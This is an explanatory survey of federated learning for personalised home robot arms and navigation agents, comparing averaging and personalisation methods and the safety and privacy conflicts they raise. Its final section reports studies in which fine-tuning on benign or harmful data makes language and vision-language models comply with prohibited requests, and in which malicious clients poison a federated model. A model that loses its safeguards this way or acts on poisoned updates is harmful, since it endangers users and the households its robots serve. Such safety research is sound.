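# Safety and privacy constraints in federated learning for personalised embodied agents

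## What is a federated, personalised robot, and what must it comply with?

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world, usually a robot. Federated learning trains one model on data held by many devices. Each device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a server, which combines them. A federated, personalised robot takes part in this shared training and also adapts to its own user. This approach is attractive for household robots because their most useful training data would be recordings of the inside of people's homes. Such a robot must meet technical limits on safety and privacy, as well as the legal duties that apply to the machine and its data.

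Suppose a manufacturer has placed 1,000 identical robot arms in private homes, where they fetch objects, tidy them away and hand them to people. Every arm left the factory with the same learned model. One works for a wheelchair user, who takes objects while seated. Another works in a home with a toddler, who is usually near the floor and often in unexpected places. The manufacturer would like all the arms to improve from what happens in each home, without collecting the videos.

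### The policy inside the robot

A policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into actions. General-purpose robots increasingly use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write it as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

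which is the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything the robot has observed so far ($o_{\le t}$) and the instruction $l$. The observations are camera images and, in some systems, the positions of the robot's own joints. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

When a robot is told "bring me the blue mug", a vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe one patch of the picture. A language backbone then processes these tokens together with the words of the instruction. In open models, the backbone has 2 to 7 billion parameters, according to *Physical AI* (2026). Finally, an action decoder converts the backbone's output into hand positions and gripper commands, as *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes. Some decoders output movements as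 if they were words, but most current generalist models instead add a smaller module that starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. Many output several future actions at once, so the robot commits to a short stretch of motion before it processes a new image.

Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to assign higher probability to the actions a human demonstrator took in the same situation. The objective has no term for distance from people or grip force, so a VLA trained this way keeps clear of people only to the extent that its demonstrators did.

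### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google for phones, with next-word prediction on the keyboard as one of the uses they had in mind. Each participant is a client. For the 1,000 arms, one round would go like this:

1. The server picks some or all of the arms and sends them the current shared model.
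2. Each arm trains its copy for a while on its own trajectories, the recorded sequences of observations and actions from its task attempts.
3. Each arm sends back its update, which is the change in the parameters, along with a count of the samples it trained on. The trajectories stay in the home.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, a step that goes by the name of aggregation, and the next round starts from there.

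The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging. If client $k$ trained on $n_k$ samples and ended the round with parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, and all $K$ clients together hold $n$ samples, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

In a fleet of three homes, a couple who use their robot arm all day have provided 600 samples, the toddler's family 300, and the wheelchair user, whose arm arrived last, 100. Their weights are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One parameter starts at 2.0 in the shared model. Local training moves it to 1.9 in the couple's home, 2.1 in the toddler's and 3.0 in the wheelchair user's, so the new shared value is 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.07. Training on the wheelchair user's data raised the parameter by 1.0, but in the shared model she receives, it has risen by only 0.07.

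The weights also depend on which homes are online. *FedVLN* (Zhou and Wang, 2022), an early federated system for robots that navigate houses, computes them only over the homes that take part in a given round. If the couple's arm is switched off, the remaining weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the parameter becomes 2.325. If all 1,000 arms take part and have equal amounts of data, each home has a weight of one thousandth. Among participating homes, the weights depend only on the number of samples, so a household with unusual needs or risks gets no extra weight.

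Labelling and model size make federated learning harder in practice on a robot arm than on a phone. McMahan and colleagues listed, among the ideal conditions for their method, labels that arise naturally from use, such as the next word someone types. Robot training needs an instruction for each trajectory and usually a person to demonstrate the task. In *ForgeVLA* (2026), clients hold only unannotated camera and action logs, which are probably closer to what a home would produce, and the system recovers each instruction on the device by choosing from a fixed list. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* that one full exchange of π0.5, an openly released VLA, takes 7.24 GB. At 1 MB per second, the upload speed McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones, that is about two hours per arm per round.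 Exchanging only a compact add-on set of trainable parameters cuts this to 0.24 GB, and in simulation it did not lower that model's success rate.

### Why homes differ, and what averaging does to them

McMahan and colleagues noted when they introduced federated learning that one person's data reflect that person's habits and do not represent the population. The problem is worse for robots because each home keeps its mugs in a different cupboard, and the camera sees them from a different height and under different light. People also phrase the same request differently, or point and mumble. If the user is in a wheelchair, the robot's trajectories mostly end at lap height.

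Even robots of the same model can record different movements for the same task. Duan and colleagues gave three sites the same low-cost arm, the SO-101, and had each record demonstrations of stacking cubes. At two of the sites, the recorded wrist rotations were 101.8° apart, on opposite sides of zero and with no overlap, because the sites had calibrated their arms differently and the operators moved differently. A command that turns the gripper correctly at one site would turn it the wrong way at the other.

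When a server averages models that have adapted to such different places, the result may not work, because the average of two good neural networks can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two small digit-recognition models gave a poor model when the two had started training from different random parameters, but a better model than either when they had started from the same parameters. Every round therefore begins with a common model, but the problem returns if the clients' models then move far from it. In *Co-VLA*, Li, Er and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a small VLA, each on one simulated task, and measured every copy on the other nine. A copy that fitted its own task well could have a much higher error on the others.

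Two groups have compared plain federated averaging with pooled training, in which one computer holds everybody's data, both in simulation and on physical arms.

| Study | Setting | Federated averaging | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Simulation, 40 tasks, π0.5 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Duan and colleagues | Simulation, 40 tasks, SmolVLA | 75.25% | 90.0% |
| Duan and colleagues | Real arms, two sites, π0.5 | 55.0% | 70.8% |
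| Duan and colleagues | Real arms, three sites, π0.5 | 43.3% | 67.8% |
| Miao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *FedVLA* | Simulation, four household tasks | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| Miao and colleagues | Real arm, four household tasks | 53.3% | 63.4% |

The figures are success rates. Duan and colleagues attribute the gap between their two simulated models to pretraining. π0.5 was pretrained on over 10,000 hours of robot data and needed only small changes, whereas SmolVLA was pretrained on roughly 100 hours, so each client had to change it a lot and the copies diverged. Pretraining explains the results on real arms less well, because there the well-pretrained π0.5 fell 15.8 percentage points behind pooled training at two sites and 24.5 points behind at three. The averaged policy usually reached the right cube but then failed to grip it stably or place it precisely. The pooled model was trained on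 the same mismatched recordings and performed better, so some of the loss must come from averaging parameters rather than from the variety of the data. These were cube-stacking trials, 120 and 180 per model, judged by a human operator and not conducted in homes.

Zhou and Wang's results show a separate problem, which is that one model for everybody can perform worse than a model fitted to the place, whether training averages models or pools the data. They treated each scanned real building in their simulator as a client. Once deployed to new buildings, agents that trained only in their own building reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts with one model design and 68.9% with another. Agents that shared one fully averaged model managed 62.4% and 65.8%, and a single model trained on all the pooled data managed 64.8% and 65.3%. The margin is a few points in a navigation task that counts stopping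 within 3 metres of the goal as success, a much looser standard than an arm would need to pass someone a hot drink.

### Three demands

Personalisation means fitting a robot's behaviour to its user, its home or its body. It can involve parameters that stay on one robot, stored preferences, or a shared model that takes the user's situation as input.

Privacy constraints limit what others, including the maker, other clients and anyone who intercepts the traffic, can learn about the household. Zhou and Wang note that a home robot's data contain what the house looks like, what the user said and what the user did. Miao and colleagues add personal preferences and health conditions. Federated learning keeps the recordings at home, but the updates it shares can still reveal information about them. McMahan and colleagues give the simple example of a text model whose update reveals exactly which words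 the user typed.

Safety constraints limit what the robot may do, regardless of the task or the user's preferences. For example, they may set a minimum distance from a face or a maximum speed near people, or require the robot to keep blades out of a child's reach.

Personalisation can be partial and improve over time, so a robot that hands objects over clumsily today can do it better next week. Safety and privacy breaches are harder to repair. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues observe that a content filter cannot correct a harmful movement after the fact, as it might correct harmful text. *Position* (2026), a paper on privacy in embodied AI, argues that privacy leaks in homes are often irreversible. It treats privacy as a constraint that applies throughout the robot's life cycle and changes how the robot behaves.

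Each pair of demands can collide, and the two unusual homes show how.

Personalisation can conflict with privacy. To hand a wheelchair user a glass well, a robot arm has to learn how far she can reach, which hand she uses and how long her grip takes to close, all of which is health information. If what it learns stays on the robot, the next wheelchair user's robot has to start from scratch, but if it goes into the model update sent to the maker, that update stands out because few other homes produce anything like it.

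Personalisation can conflict with safety. One user needs a robot arm to place objects close to her body, at lap height. In another home, a toddler's parents need the arm to stop well short of any small child who wanders up to it. A single minimum distance strict enough for the child would make the arm close to useless for her, and one loose enough for her would be dangerous in the toddler's home. The limit therefore has to vary between households, and someone, or some learning process, has to decide by how much.

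Privacy and safety can conflict. If a robot's arm swings within a few centimetres of a toddler's head, the best evidence for fixing the fault is the recording, but it also captures the child, the room and whatever the parents shouted. Without it, the maker may have only a model update averaged with 999 others.

### Where the combined problem was set out

Borazjani, Abdisarabshali and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Task (M3T) Federated Foundation Models for Embodied AI*, put these demands into one framework. Their subject is the federated training of foundation models, large general-purpose models of which VLAs are a robotic kind. They propose building such a model from separable modules: encoders for each sense, a shared backbone, output heads for each task, and small adapters. A robot would then train and send only some of the modules. The challenges go under the acronym EMBODY:

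- Embodiment heterogeneity: robots differ in sensors, joints and motors.
- Modality richness and imbalance: one robot has touch and hearing, another only a camera.
- Bandwidth and compute constraints: a home robot is often a cheap, low-power device on a domestic connection.
- On-device continual learning: routines, rooms and users change after delivery.
- Distributed control and autonomy: the robot has to act without waiting for a server.
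- Yielding safety, privacy, and personalization: the robot has to fit its user while respecting privacy and operating within safety margins.

Under the last heading, they propose adding noise to updates before the updates leave the robot, with more noise on the modules that pose a higher privacy risk. They also propose running a new model in the background before letting it act. They suggest measuring collisions and other safety violations, the performance lost to privacy protection, and the gain each user gets from adaptation.

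The paper is presented as a vision paper and contains no experiments. Some of its claims are stronger than its argument supports. It rates the privacy of federated foundation models as "strong" because the raw data stay local, but it also proposes adding noise because attackers may infer data from the updates. Its table of design trade-offs sets personalisation against consistency across the fleet, privacy against model quality, and safety guarantees against the speed of exploration. The last row comes closest to the conflict between the wheelchair user's arm and the toddler's, but no row sets two of the three demands directly against each other. The benchmarks it recommends, including Habitat for navigation and BEHAVIOR-1K for household chores, are simulated environments, so they involve no real household whose data could be exposed or whose members could be injured.

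## How can a robot adapt to one user and still learn from the others?

In the fleet of three homes, local training moved one parameter in the wheelchair user's model from 2.0 to 3.0, and federated averaging then sent her robot a shared value of 2.07. Personalisation methods differ in whether her robot takes the shared value, returns to its own, or uses a value in between, and the choice can vary across parts of the model. Relying on her own data fits the robot to her reach and her kitchen, but one home produces few trajectories, and a model trained on so few can lose general skills it got from the fleet.

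None of the studies below adapted a robot to a real person. Each client is a scanned building or a simulated arena in the navigation studies, and a task or a family of tasks in the robot arm studies. The results come from simulation unless the text mentions a real arm.

### Fine-tuning the shared model at home

The simplest method leaves federated training unchanged. Once the robot has the shared model, it keeps training on its own trajectories and sends nothing further, so what it then learns about its user stays on the robot. The wheelchair user's parameter would start at 2.07 and move back towards 3.0. How close it gets depends on how long the robot trains.

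Zhou and Wang trained some agents only in each agent's own building, which worked better than full averaging. These agents had no human demonstrations to learn from, so each one sampled routes through its building and a second model wrote an instruction for each route. The instructions were about a quarter shorter than human ones, and their length varied far less. Zhou and Wang suspected that an agent trained only on them would struggle with the way people talk. A home robot arm could have a similar problem if it practised only the two or three things its user asks for most.

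Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020) changed the shared training to prepare for fine-tuning. Write $F_k(w)$ for the loss of model $w$ on client $k$'s data, meaning its average error there. Ordinary federated learning looks for one $w$ with a low average loss. Their method, Per-FedAvg, looks for

$$\min_w \sum_k F_k\big(w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of a training step. The bracket contains the model after one step of training on client $k$'s data, so the server ends up with a model that may be mediocre everywhere as it stands but improves quickly in each home.

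Either way, the robot has to repeat its fine-tuning whenever the maker releases a new shared model, or else stay on the old one.

### Keeping part of the model at home

A robot can also take part in every round but share only some of its parameters. Zhou and Wang's FedVLN did this for navigation agents that had moved into new buildings. The server maintained only a shared language encoder, the module that processes the instruction, which holds 24.6% of the parameters. The modules that process what the agent sees and choose its next move stayed in the building. Zhou and Wang reasoned that people in different houses speak much the same language, but the houses have different floor plans. Agents from the original training buildings also joined these rounds because their instructions were human-written.

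With this split, agents in new buildings reached the goal in 68.3% of attempts with one model design and 69.5% with the other, 0.9 and 0.6 points more than agents that trained alone. Without the original buildings taking part, the rates were 67.2% and 69.1%, about the same as training alone. Most of the improvement over the fully averaged model therefore came from not averaging the other modules. The small gain from sharing the language encoder seems to have depended on human-written instructions from elsewhere.

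For a VLA with billions of parameters, the part that stays in the home would more likely be an adapter, a small add-on to a frozen model. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to them. At rank 16, the two matrices contain 32,000 weights, compared with a million in the full layer. A robot could send one adapter to the server each round and keep a second one in the home.

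### Tying a personal model to the shared one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, gave each client a complete second model and a penalty for straying from the shared one. Client $k$ looks for the personal model $v_k$ that solves

$$\min_{v_k} \; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2$$

Here $w^*$ is the shared model, which the clients train together in the usual way, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the wheelchair user's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(v-3.0)^2$, which is lowest at 3.0. The best personal value is then $(3.0 + 2.07\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ her robot uses 3.0, and the fleet has no influence. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it uses 2.69, and with $\lambda = 9$ it uses 2.16, close to the shared value of 2.07.

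In each round of Ditto, the robot trains a copy of the shared model and sends it to the server. It also trains a personal model, $v_k$, which stays on the robot and is penalised for moving too far from the shared model. Ditto was also designed with corrupted clients in mind, which matters for catching unsafe updates. Storing and training two versions of a multi-billion-parameter policy would strain a household robot's memory and compute, though applying the penalty to an adapter alone would greatly reduce the load.

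None of the robot systems in this section uses Ditto. *ForgeVLA* does test an older relative, FedProx, which applies the same penalty to the copy that each client sends back. With ten simulated clients learning different tasks, success fell from 28.0% with no penalty to 11.2% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4.2% at $\lambda = 0.5$. *ForgeVLA* attributes the drop to the penalty pulling every client towards a shared model that had already lost much of its ability to tell tasks apart. Ditto's penalty acts only on the private copy, so it would not damage the shared model in this way, but a private copy held close to a bad shared model will still perform badly.

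### Sharing among similar homes

If wheelchair users operate 20 of the fleet's 1,000 arms, those 20 arms could share a model. In *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, Ghosh, Chung and colleagues (2020) had the server keep several shared models. Each client tries all of them on its own data, picks the one with the lowest loss, trains it, and sends back the update and its choice. The server then averages updates only within each group. If the 20 wheelchair users' values for our parameter cluster around 2.9, all 20 get a value close to 2.9.

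When robots are grouped and each group shares a model, only the recordings stay on the robot, because the personalisation is in the group's model. Group membership can be sensitive, because it reveals to the server that a household behaves like, for example, those of wheelchair users. Someone whose needs resemble nobody else's has no group to join. Makers can also group robots by something less personal, such as the type of robot body, as FedMVLA does.

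### Choosing layer by layer: pFedNavi

A fixed split assumes that designers know in advance which parts of a model depend on the home. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *pFedNavi*, instead let each robot work this out again in every round. Their navigation agent consists of an encoder, which processes the instruction, a decoder, which picks the next move, and a critic, which estimates during training how promising the robot's situation is. The rules differ by module:

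- The encoder's word representations and its recurrent language network always come from the server.
- The projection layer that passes the encoder's result to the decoder is always personalised.
- Each decoder layer is personal or shared, depending on a test.
- The critic always stays on the robot, because the value of standing in a particular doorway depends on the building.

For the test, the robot mixes the shared copy of each decoder layer $\ell$ with its own copy from the last time it trained:

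$$\hat{\theta}_\ell = (1-\alpha_\ell)\,\theta_\ell^{\text{shared}} + \alpha_\ell\,\theta_\ell^{\text{own}}$$

The robot then takes two training steps on the mixing coefficients $\alpha_\ell$, using a small batch of its own demonstrations, to find the mix that best imitates the demonstrator. A layer becomes personal if its coefficient reaches 0.6. Yang and colleagues chose 0.6 instead of 0.5 to exclude borderline layers.

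Suppose the wheelchair user's parameter is in such a layer, with a coefficient of 0.7. The mixed value is 0.3 × 2.07 + 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.72, and the robot personalises the layer because 0.7 is above the threshold. If the coefficient were 0.55, the robot would take the shared value of 2.07 unchanged, even though its data gave slightly more weight to its own copy.

The value 2.72 serves only for the test. For the layers that pass, and for the projection layer, the robot goes back to the two copies and combines them with a separate weight for every single parameter:

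$$\theta^{\text{start}} = \theta^{\text{own}} + W \odot (\theta^{\text{shared}} - \theta^{\text{own}})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each parameter has its own weight in $W$. A weight of 0 keeps the robot's own value and 1 takes the shared one, the reverse of $\alpha$. With a weight of 0.2, the wheelchair user's parameter becomes 3.0 + 0.2 × (2.07 − 3.0) = 2.81. Another parameter in the same layer might have a weight of 0.9 and end up close to the fleet's value. The robot learns these weights thoroughly in the second round, then adjusts them by one step in each later round. Starting from the combined parameters, it trains for five passes over its own data.

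In pFedNavi, the robot uploads its encoder and decoder after training, including the layers it has just personalised, and the server averages them into the next shared model. Only the critic, which the robot needs only for training, stays on the robot. The robot can reject the average for a personal layer, but the maker still receives the robot's version of that layer.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated benchmarks built from scans of real buildings. Room-to-Room (R2R) has about 7,000 routes with English instructions, and Room-across-Room (RxR) is larger and multilingual. Each building was a client, and a fifth of the clients trained in each round. The agent used image features from a pretrained vision network, either ResNet or CLIP. They compared their method with FedVLN's plain averaging and with a model trained on pooled data. In the table below, path match measures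 how closely the robot followed the intended route.

| Benchmark | Measure | pFedNavi | Plain averaging | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, ResNet | Success | 54.5% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| R2R, ResNet | Path match | 54.8% | 50.8% | 56.0% |
| R2R, CLIP | Success | 60.7% | 59.5% | 61.5% |
| R2R, CLIP | Path match | 57.1% | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| RxR, ResNet | Success | 40.1% | 39.9% | 41.3% |
| RxR, ResNet | Path match | 52.9% | 50.7% | 53.6% |

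The headline claim of up to 7.5% better success is a relative gain from the first row, equal to 3.8 percentage points. On RxR, success rose by 0.2 points, which is too small to mean much, particularly since Yang and colleagues compared an average over clients for their own method with a single overall figure for plain averaging. Path match improved more consistently, by two to four points.

I think the more informative result is that personalising the whole model, by fusing all layers for each client, cut success on RxR to 32.7%, seven points lower than when all layers were shared. A single building's data was not enough to train a whole personal model, so the main reason to choose layers carefully is that personalising too many substantially reduces success.

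pFedNavi also reached a target loss in 208 rounds where plain averaging took 288, which Yang and colleagues describe as 1.38 times faster. But a round took 3.6 minutes instead of 2.2. If those timings apply to the same runs, the total comes to about 749 minutes against 634, so it was slower by the clock. On real robots, where uploading may take longer than training, saving 80 rounds could still be worth it.

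### Mixtures of experts for robot arms

A mixture of experts is a model with several small modules, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each token. The design appeals to people working on mixed fleets because experts can specialise, one in drawers and another in bottles, without interfering with each other. Federated averaging can undo this specialisation because expert 3 on one robot may have learned something quite different from expert 3 on another.

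Miao and colleagues handled the problem by adjusting the averaging weights. Their FedVLA divides the policy into a stem, which turns camera images and joint positions into tokens, a trunk, which contains the experts, and a head, which produces actions. The stem and head stay on the robot. The trunk goes to the server, together with a count of how often each expert was active. The server compares these counts for every pair of clients, which gives a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and weights client $i$ by

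$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}}$$

separately for each layer. Say that the couple's arm and the toddler family's arm have a similarity of 0.9, and the wheelchair user's arm has 0.3 with each of them. Counting each arm's similarity to itself as 1, the sums are 2.2, 2.2 and 1.6, and the weights are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27. She does better than the 0.1 she got for her small dataset. But the rule still gives the least say to the client that resembles the others least, so her robot has to rely on its private stem and head to make up the difference.

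*ROBOFL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) moves the experts to the server. Each client trains one LoRA adapter on its own family of tasks and uploads it. The server installs each adapter as an expert in a slot reserved for that client, instead of averaging the adapters, then trains a router and refines the experts on its own demonstrations. It then merges the experts into one global adapter, and each client receives an equal blend of its own refined expert and the global adapter. If refinement left the wheelchair user's change of +1.0 in place and the global adapter contained the fleet's change of +0.07, her robot would start the next round at 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.035, or about 2.54.

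Merging has to work on complete updates, because averaging the thin matrices separately can cancel the updates out. For example, a one-number adapter with $B = 2$ and $A = 3$ adds $BA = 6$ to the layer, and so does one with $B = -2$ and $A = -3$. Their average should also add 6, but averaging the $B$s and $A$s separately gives $0 \times 0 = 0$.

| System | Setting | System's success | Plain averaging | Pooled training |
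|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Simulation, 4 household tasks | 63.3% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| Miao and colleagues | Real arm, 4 household tasks | 63.3% | 53.3% | 63.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulation (RoboTwin 2.0), 50 tasks | 83.1% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulation (RLBench), 8 tasks | 41.3% | not reported | 52.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real arm, 6 tasks | 59.2% | not reported | 46.9% |

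FedVLA nearly matched pooled training in both settings. Its reported success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of one fifteenth, and its ten-point lead over plain averaging on the real arm amounts to three more successes in 15 at opening a drawer and one more in 15 at each of the other tasks. Its parts also depend on each other, which makes it hard to isolate what each contributes. When plain averaging replaced the similarity weights, the full design's success rate on the real arm was only 26.7%, about half that of the separate plain-averaging baseline.

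More surprisingly, RoboFL beat pooled training by 12 points on the real arm, over 60 trials per task. However, the pooled model was a single adapter, while RoboFL used a router and four experts, so some of the advantage may come from the larger assembled model. Testing this would require a pooled mixture of experts. The published scores are also for the assembled model, so they don't measure whether the blend each client gets back serves that client better than the shared version would. The RoboTwin 2.0 results come from one simulation seed, and Zhang and colleagues advise against reading much into differences of a few points.

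RoboFL handles privacy in nearly the opposite way to FedVLN. The server has to see each client's adapter separately and store it in that client's slot, so the maker holds the personal part of the model. That may suit the factories and laboratories the paper is aimed at, but it would suit the wheelchair user less. Zhang and colleagues state that they claim no formal privacy guarantee.

Scores for the same method vary widely between papers. FedVLA, for example, has no official code. *ForgeVLA* reports 0.2% on one benchmark for a community reimplementation that uses a model about a fiftieth the size of ForgeVLA's, while Zhang and colleagues rebuilt FedVLA on their own large model and got 79.3% on RoboTwin 2.0. Scores therefore have some value for comparing methods within a paper, but not across papers.

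### Learning what the user wants

The methods so far adjust how the robot behaves. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover the goal behind a person's behaviour, expressed as a reward function that scores every situation and action. For a handover, the reward might be a weighted sum of how close the object is to the user's lap and how far it is from her face. Each user would have her own weights, and there would be few of them, so a handful of demonstrations might be enough to learn them.

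The common maximum-entropy version treats a demonstrated trajectory $\tau$ as more likely the more reward it collects:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\, \theta^\top \phi(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, such as the two distances, and $\theta$ holds their weights. The factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. The robot adjusts $\theta$ until the user's demonstrations become likely.

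In *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, Millard and Baheri (2026) had each client learn a reward function from demonstrations locally and send its weights to a server, which combined them once. The server evaluated each client's reward on a common grid, rescaled it into a distribution, and found the distribution that takes the least total work to reshape into all the others, known as the Wasserstein barycentre. In small simulated mazes with three clients, the combined reward led to success in 90.5% of attempts, compared with 85.1% for averaging the weights and 84.2% for each client's own reward, with standard deviations of around ten points.

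For personalisation the trouble is what they are trying to recover. Their guarantee has the form

$$\lVert \bar{r} - r^* \rVert_2 \le C \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i \varepsilon_i}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the combined reward, $r^*$ is one true reward that everybody shares, $\alpha_i$ is client $i$'s weight and $\varepsilon_i$ is how far its learned reward lies from the true one. Every difference between users counts as error. Some differences were errors: several clients had seen too few situations and concluded that obstacles were attractive, and the combined reward corrected this. But a preference for handovers at lap height is no mistake, and the same procedure would smooth it away. A sensible design would pool the part about obstacles and leave the part about handovers at home. Millard and Baheri leave personalised fine-tuning to future work.

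The grid also seriously limits the method, which stores a cost for every pair of grid points. A simulated two-link pendulum needed about 10,000 points, or 100 million pairs. Where the grid had to be coarse, the method did noticeably worse than plain averaging. A seven-jointed arm with five positions per joint would need 78,125 points, or 6.1 billion pairs, even without actions in the grid.

### Changing text instead of weights

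Some robots use a language model as a planner above the policy. The planner breaks "tidy the kitchen" into steps and calls a stored skill for each one. Such a robot can adapt to its user without training. Its prompt can include an instruction to hand things over at lap height from the left, its memory can record that the blue mug lives in the lower cupboard, and its skill library can gain a new routine. By default, all of this stays on the robot. The user can also read, correct or delete it, which she cannot do with preferences stored in model weights.

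Federated agent optimisation extends this to a fleet, with clients sending changes to prompts, memories or skills instead of weight updates. The server cannot average two sentences, so it has to select, merge or rewrite them and then check that the result still works. Sending text is risky for privacy because anyone who sees a note about a user's weak grip can simply read it, whereas getting information out of a weight update takes an attack. Text can also only steer abilities the robot already has, so no prompt will teach it to place a glass gently at lap height if its policy cannot already do that. None of the robot studies in this section shares text in this way, so there are no success rates to compare.

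### The case for one shared policy

A shared model might need no personal parts if the server combined client updates better than by averaging them. *ForgeVLA* takes this approach. Its server looks for a combined update that preserves each client's contribution. If one client's update is 1 unit east and another's is 1 unit north, their average is half a unit in each direction, so half of each client's update is lost. ForgeVLA aims for a full unit in each direction, with a restraining term that keeps the result near the average in case the updates conflict badly. With the default setting, the result in this example is about 0.92 units in each direction. A second component trains the model to keep its internal representations of different tasks apart.

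With ten clients and three tasks each, this approach had higher success rates than plain averaging on all four simulated benchmarks. The largest gain was from 28.8% to 55.2%, on a benchmark where pooled training reached 75.8%, and the smallest was from 97.6% to 98.6%. The approach was also demonstrated on a real arm, but without reported success rates. The best evidence against it is in the same paper, where the shared model succeeded 85.6% of the time when each client had five tasks, 41.6% with three and 2% with one. A single model did worse when clients had less in common, and homes differ a good deal.

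Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Easy Clients*, defend the single policy on different grounds. Personalisation produces many policies, each fitted to its own environment, and a robot in a new place may have to adapt its personal part again before it works well. They prefer one policy that works in an unfamiliar room from the start.

The method, FedDIA, changes how much each client counts in the average. Each client measures how well the shared policy performs in its environment before local training, and how well its own version performs afterwards. The server rescales the improvement to a number $I$ between 0 and 1. It treats a poor starting score as a sign of a difficult environment, and rescales that difficulty to a number $D$ on the same range. The client's score is $I(1+D)$, and its weight is proportional to $e^{I(1+D)}$. Suppose the couple's arm has stopped improving, the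 toddler family's arm is halfway on both scales, and the wheelchair user's arm is in the hardest environment and improving fastest. Their scores are 0, 0.75 and 2, and their weights are about 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The shared parameter becomes 2.71, compared with 2.07 when clients were weighted by data. This suits the wheelchair user much better, and she needs no personal model. But the couple's arm also receives 2.71, although the couple's own data pointed to 1.9.

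Tun and colleagues trained eight simulated wheeled robots in small arenas, four of them empty and four with pillars. Across five types of arena, two of them new to the robots, FedDIA reached the goal in 75.5% of attempts, compared with 68.7% for plain averaging. In a simulated living room that no robot had trained in, the success rates were 74.8% and 61.3%. This is the only study here that reports collisions among its main results. FedDIA's policy hit something in 6.4% of living-room attempts, about half the rate for plain averaging. None of the methods compared with FedDIA was personalised, so the experiments show a better way to build a shared policy but don't test the argument against personal ones.

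That argument is strongest on a robot's first day. A new arm joining FedVLA would receive the trunk but would have to train its own stem and head before it could do much, whereas pFedNavi's server holds a complete shared encoder and decoder to start from. After the first day, Zhou and Wang's results favour local adaptation, since their agents did better in new buildings once they had explored and adapted. A maker could ship a policy trained the way Tun and colleagues suggest and add a local part later. None of these studies compared that combination with a shared policy alone in homes that were new to both.

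## What new risks does adapting a robot to one user create?

Studies of personalised robots have mostly measured whether the robot finishes its task. An arm that has adapted to the wheelchair user may no longer do what made it safe to ship, such as stopping when a hand enters its path. All the risks below can arise without an attacker, but deliberate poisoning can add to them. In *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a federated language model became significantly less safe once a fifth of its clients were malicious.

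### Further training can wear away safe behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and their customers often train the models further for a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this further training weakens the refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary, harmless datasets, then sent them 330 requests that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. One pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on instructions about images raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 18.8%.

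Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might work against its training to refuse. *DataShield* (2026) supports the second explanation with experiments in which fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests but complied more readily with requests in general. However, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training methods designed to protect old abilities largely preserved refusals, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) looks for a way to restore lost refusals.

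Models that take images as well as text are closer to the backbone of a VLA than text-only models are. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained LoRA adapters for one such model, Gemma3-4B, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They asked it unrelated questions about other images, and an automated judge scored its answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the score rose from 1.4 to 39.1. The paper reports the same 39.1 for a much smaller adapter trained only on harmful data, so one of the figures may be an error. When all the training data was harmful, the score was 70.7 on questions with images but 41.2 on text-only questions. Few households would produce data this bad, but a maker who tests a robot's language skills only with written requests could miss much of the damage.

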